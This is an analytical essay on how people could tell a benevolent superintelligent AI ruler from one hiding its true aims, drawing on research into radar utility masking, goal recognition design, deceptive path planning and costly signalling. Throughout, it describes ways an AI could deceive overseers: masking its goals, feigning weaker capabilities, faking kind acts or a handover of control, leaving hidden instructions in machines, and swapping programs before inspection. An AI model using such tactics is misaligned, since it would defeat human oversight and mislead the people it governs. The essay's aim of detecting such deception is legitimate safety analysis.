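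The shopper gives up little by disguising her aims because she likes both drinks. If she cared only about tea, she would buy ten packets in the first week and five in the second. To pass for someone who wants equal amounts of both drinks, she would have to buy only 3⅓ packets each week, losing more than half her tea. Similarly, a keeper would give up little to imitate a steward that wanted nearly the same things, but much more to imitate one that wanted something very different.

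### What the radars lost

The 2021 paper simulates a radar that sets two quantities in each of 50 rounds, in response to a target's manoeuvres. For the same amount of masking, a radar with a quadratic utility function had to deviate from its best responses about a tenth as much as one with a linear utility function. The deviation needed to hide an aim therefore depends partly on the aim.

*Meta-Cognition. An Inverse-Inverse Reinforcement Learning Approach for Cognitive Radars* (Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry, 2022) adds errors to the adversary's measurements. The adversary now uses a statistical test, and the radar balances its performance against the chance that its true utility function fails that test. These are the results over 20 rounds when the adversary limits its false-alarm rate to 5 per cent.

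| Weight the radar puts on confusing the adversary | How often its true aims fail the test | Radar's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 0.001 |
| 10 | 17% | 0.008 |
| 100 | 25% | 0.005 |
| 1,000 | 68% | 0.043 |
| 10,000 | 74% | 0.077 |
| 100,000 | 93% | 0.05 |

The losses do not rise steadily, perhaps because the search method takes random steps and may stop at a solution that is only better than those near it. When the adversary allowed more false alarms, the radar could make its true aims fail the adversary's test every time, but its loss was then 0.3 or 0.4.

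Pattanayak and colleagues do not state whether these losses are per round or in total. Their settings imply that a radar that maximised its utility would earn about 1.2 per round, or about 23 over the whole test. A loss of 0.043 is therefore small either way, at about 4 per cent of the per-round figure or 0.2 per cent of the total. However, the adversary could hardly see what the radar was doing, because the typical error in the adversary's measurements was about 0.45, while most of the radar's best responses were below 0.3.

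### From radars to rulers

The radar has to know which method of inference the adversary uses. *How can a Radar Mask its Cognition?* (Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry, 2022) extends the masking to other methods but keeps this condition. A ruler could easily meet the condition, since it could read everything people had published about how they judged its aims.

Pattanayak and colleagues also assume that the adversary does not suspect masking, which is much less realistic for people who already wonder whether they live under a keeper. They suggest treating the suspicious case as a game in which the adversary moves first and the radar responds, but they leave it unsolved and note that such a game may have no single stable outcome. *Inverse-Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry, 2022) raises the possibility that an adversary could design its probes to defeat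 the masking, but people under a ruler would have no control over the probes.

A successful mask also doesn't convince the adversary that the radar has a different goal. In the noisy version, the adversary concludes that the radar isn't maximising anything. People are unlikely to believe this of a superintelligence that had rebuilt the solar system, so a ruler would need to offer them a plausible false aim. The shopper's equal baskets suggest such an aim, but the radar results don't measure how convincing it would be.

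The 2022 paper on inverse-inverse reinforcement learning also covers an agent that hides its budget instead of its utility function. The agent acts as if its limits were slightly different from the real ones. In a simulation of 100 rounds, the better it hid its true limits, the further it had to depart from them. A ruler could do the same to seem less capable than it is. If people believed it could not build habitats for everyone, they would not count the lack of habitats against it.

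The results therefore suggest that a ruler could hide small differences between its aims and a steward's while giving up little. They provide little evidence about large differences. Where a steward and a keeper would make exactly the same choices, the ruler has no difference in behavior to hide.

### How long a goal can stay hidden

Computer scientists who study goal recognition ask how soon an observer can tell which goal an agent is pursuing. In 2014, Keren, Gal and Karpas proposed measuring this by worst-case distinctiveness, the greatest number of steps an agent can take before its actions reveal its goal. *Generalising Planning Environment Redesign* (2024) defines it, for two goals, as the length of the longest sequence of steps that could begin a plan for either goal.

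Suppose a robot stands in the middle of the bottom row of a five-by-five board. It wants to reach one of the two top corners, and an observer doesn't know which. Either corner is six moves away, four up and two sideways. If the robot always takes a shortest route, it can make all four upward moves before a sideways move reveals which corner it wants, so the worst-case distinctiveness is 4.

An observer who can change the board can identify the robot's goal much sooner. If she puts a wall above the starting square, the robot has to step left or right at once, and a step in the wrong direction would make its route longer. The worst-case distinctiveness falls to 0, although each corner is still only six moves away. Goal recognition design changes an agent's surroundings in this way so that its goal shows earlier.

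A ruler would design the environment in which it acts. *Generalising Planning Environment Redesign* also covers goal privacy, where the designer wants to prevent observers from recognising the goal. A ruler could arrange its industry so that every project began with the same mines and power stations. In the earlier example, two rulers copied machines for 39 years and turned them into habitats or laboratories in the fortieth, so the worst-case distinctiveness was 39 years. If the finished product were a computer with unknown contents, observers might never learn the goal.

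The measure depends on how the observer thinks the agent plans. *Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents using Machine Learning* (2024) extends it to agents that do not plan perfectly, such as those that put too much weight on the near future. An impatient ruler might turn towards its real goal earlier than a patient one, so people who misjudged its patience would also misjudge how long they had to wait for its actions to reveal that goal.

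Publishing the ruler's plans might reveal less than people hoped. *Topology of Privacy* (2017) considers an agent that can guarantee reaching any state it chooses, and that reveals one by one what it would do in each state other than its goal. Whatever the goal, the agent can order these disclosures so that every state it hasn't yet mentioned could still be the goal. With 100 states, it could reveal what it would do in 98 of them and still leave two possible goals. A ruler could similarly publish nearly all its plans truthfully and leave out the one that would reveal its goal.

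### Taking a longer route

A robot that takes a longer route can mislead an observer about its destination as well as delay recognition of it. It could go up four squares, take one step towards the right-hand corner, then go three squares left to the left-hand corner. After five moves, an observer who assumed that it took shortest routes would be sure it was heading for the right-hand corner. The deception takes two extra moves, which makes the route a third longer.

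In their 2017 work on deceptive path planning, Masters and Sardina distinguished hiding the true goal from showing a false one. They also looked for the last point on a route at which the deception still works, after which the true goal looks most likely. To deceive for as long as possible, a planner should place that point late in the route.

A ruler might disguise its aim by building habitats that it later converts to laboratories. How much extra energy and matter this takes depends on what it can reuse. If it can keep the hulls, power supply and soil, it may need very little. If people can find a structure that is useless for anything but its stated purpose, that structure is therefore stronger evidence of the ruler's aim.

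### Signals that are costly to fake

The economist Michael Spence explained in 1973 when an observer can trust a signal from someone who has a reason to lie. In his example, employers can't see who is talented, and they pay 2 to workers with at least a certain amount of education and 1 to everyone else. Each unit of education takes effort worth 0.5 to a talented worker and 1 to an untalented one. If the higher wage requires 1.5 units, a talented worker gains 1 in wages for effort worth 0.75, while an untalented worker would need effort worth 1.5 for the same gain. Only the talented workers get the education, so employers can identify them even if it taught nothing useful.

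If employers asked for only half a unit, everyone would gain by getting it, and employers would learn nothing from it. A signal works only if the wrong type would lose more than it gained by faking it.

Most kind acts by a ruler, like the half unit, are too small to reveal its aims. Giving everyone 10 megawatts takes almost none of the surplus, and a keeper could have many reasons to value people's trust more than that energy. To tell a steward from a keeper, a signal would have to use up a large part of the surplus. For example, the ruler could let half the Sun's light escape into space, where it could never recover it. A steward that cared only about people now alive would hardly miss the energy, but a keeper that wanted as much energy as possible would lose half of what it wanted. Even this would not expose a keeper with modest needs, and a steward that hoped to support trillions of future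 people might refuse to do it.

### Patience and pretence

A ruler can also pay for trust with time, by postponing its real project while it acts like a steward. Suppose the project would be worth the same amount to it every year, and it gives each year δ times the weight of the year before. If it pretends for T years, and can save nothing for later, it loses this share of the project's total value:

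1 − δᵀ

| Weight on next year (δ) | Lost by pretending for 1 year | For 100 years | Forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | Almost 100% | 100% |
| 0.99 | 1% | 63% | 100% |
| 0.999999 | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 100% |

A good first year is stronger evidence about a ruler if the ruler is impatient, because an impatient ruler would give up a great deal by pretending for that long. But people don't know how patient their ruler is, and a very patient one could pretend for a century and lose almost nothing. This fits Greenblatt's estimate that a short delay would lose an AI less than a billionth of the resources it could reach.

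The last column suggests a comforting argument that if a keeper pretends forever, it never starts its real project and in practice spends the surplus as a steward would. People would then have the habitats, the energy and the freedom to use them, whatever the ruler secretly wanted.

The argument fails if the ruler can pursue its project while pretending to have a different one. It could surround the Sun with computers for its own research and claim that they ran happy minds. People could never tell the difference, so the ruler could keep pretending forever without giving up any of its research.

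More generally, if people can check only a share v of what the ruler does with the surplus, the ruler loses at most v × (1 − δᵀ) of its project's value by pretending for T years. If they can check only habitats that use 0.01 per cent of the surplus, a keeper that pretends forever loses at most 0.01 per cent of that value, while the rest of the surplus goes to its project.

The argument does hold for things people can check by living with them. If a habitat has had good air and open doors for ten thousand years, the people who lived there really had both. But the ruler could still have deceived them about other things, such as whether anyone was recording their lives.

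It also gives people no evidence in advance. In year 50, a ruler that will pretend forever looks the same as one that will stop in year 51. Similarly, in the race ending of AI 2027, the AI looks friendly until it kills everyone.

### Allowing for fakes

Faking can enter the Bayesian calculation as a single number. Suppose a steward would produce some piece of evidence with probability pₛ, and a keeper that wasn't pretending would produce it with probability pₖ. If a keeper that would not otherwise have produced the evidence fakes it with probability f, the likelihood ratio is

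pₛ / (pₖ + (1 − pₖ) × f)

For the habitats that anyone may visit, pₛ was 0.4 and pₖ was 0.05. A keeper could fake this evidence by building real habitats only to impress people. The last column assumes that people began by thinking a steward and a keeper equally likely. (All the numbers in this example are illustrative.)

| Chance that a keeper fakes (f) | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a steward |
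|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 89% |
| 0.01 | 6.7 | 87% |
| 0.1 | 2.8 | 73% |
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 54% |
| 0.5 | 0.76 | 43% |
| 1 | 0.4 | 29% |

Once f exceeds about 0.37, seeing the habitats makes it less likely that the ruler is a steward. A keeper that strongly wants to look kind would then be more likely to build them than a steward, which might have other priorities.

The chance of faking also limits how strong any evidence can be. The ratio can never exceed pₛ / f, however unlikely an honest keeper would be to perform the act. An act could multiply the odds by 100 only if people were confident that a keeper had less than one chance in a hundred of faking it.

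Collecting more evidence does not remove this limit if the same ruler can fake all of it. Suppose there are three independent signs of kindness, each with the same probabilities as the habitats. Without faking, the three together would multiply the odds by 512. If 30 per cent of keepers would fake every sign that people looked for, a steward would show all three only about 6 per cent of the time, while a keeper would do so about 30 per cent of the time. The ratio is about 0.2, so a ruler that passed every test would probably be a keeper.

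This result assumes that stewards don't try to reassure anyone. A steward that saw that people were frightened might also produce every sign they asked for. If 30 per cent of stewards did so, the ratio would rise to about 1.15, and passing all the tests would provide almost no evidence either way.

### Giving up control

People therefore need acts that a keeper would rarely fake, even if it knew they were watching. Giving up control irreversibly is a good candidate. In the earlier example, a steward does this with probability 0.2 and a keeper with probability 0.002, a ratio of 100. If a keeper would also fake it with probability 0.01, the ratio falls to about 17, and if the probability of faking is 0.1, it falls to about 2.

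The ruler could fake the transfer itself. It might hand over a fleet of ships and dismantle its weapons in public while keeping others elsewhere. People can confirm that the ruler has destroyed a particular weapon much more easily than they can confirm that no others exist. They might also rely on machines the ruler had designed, and a hidden instruction in those machines could return control to the ruler years later.

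A real transfer of power could also mislead the ruler's subjects. If the ruler had kept them for research and the research was finished, it would lose nothing by letting them go, so their release would not be a costly signal in Spence's sense. The ruler could also spend several generations teaching people to want what it wanted and then let them govern themselves. They would carry on its project even though it had given up the power to command them.

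A ruler's refusal to give up control is only weak evidence that it is a keeper, since most stewards might refuse too. With the probabilities above and no faking, a steward refuses with probability 0.8 and a keeper with probability 0.998, so a refusal multiplies the odds that the ruler is a steward by about 0.8.

### Inspectors the ruler did not choose

A ruler would give up far less by letting people inspect its computers. If it picks the inspectors, it can pick people who are easy to fool or who already admire it. People could instead choose the inspectors by lot and let them decide where to go. A ruler with something to hide would then have to prepare every site for any visitor, which is more work than preparing one tour.

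Choosing inspectors by lottery does not protect people against a ruler that has influenced everyone eligible. If the ruler wrote the textbooks, every inspector would start with its account of what the machines do. Inspectors would probably also need AI tools to read the records, and the ruler might have built those tools.

The ruler could also change what a computer was doing before inspectors arrived. A ship might take weeks to reach a collector near Mercury's orbit, and a computer there could load a different program in a second. Inspectors could rely more on things that the ruler could not change in that time, such as the layout of a habitat or the age of its trees. For computers, people would need equipment that permanently recorded every program from the day each machine first ran. They would have to build it themselves and install it before the ruler had anything to hide.
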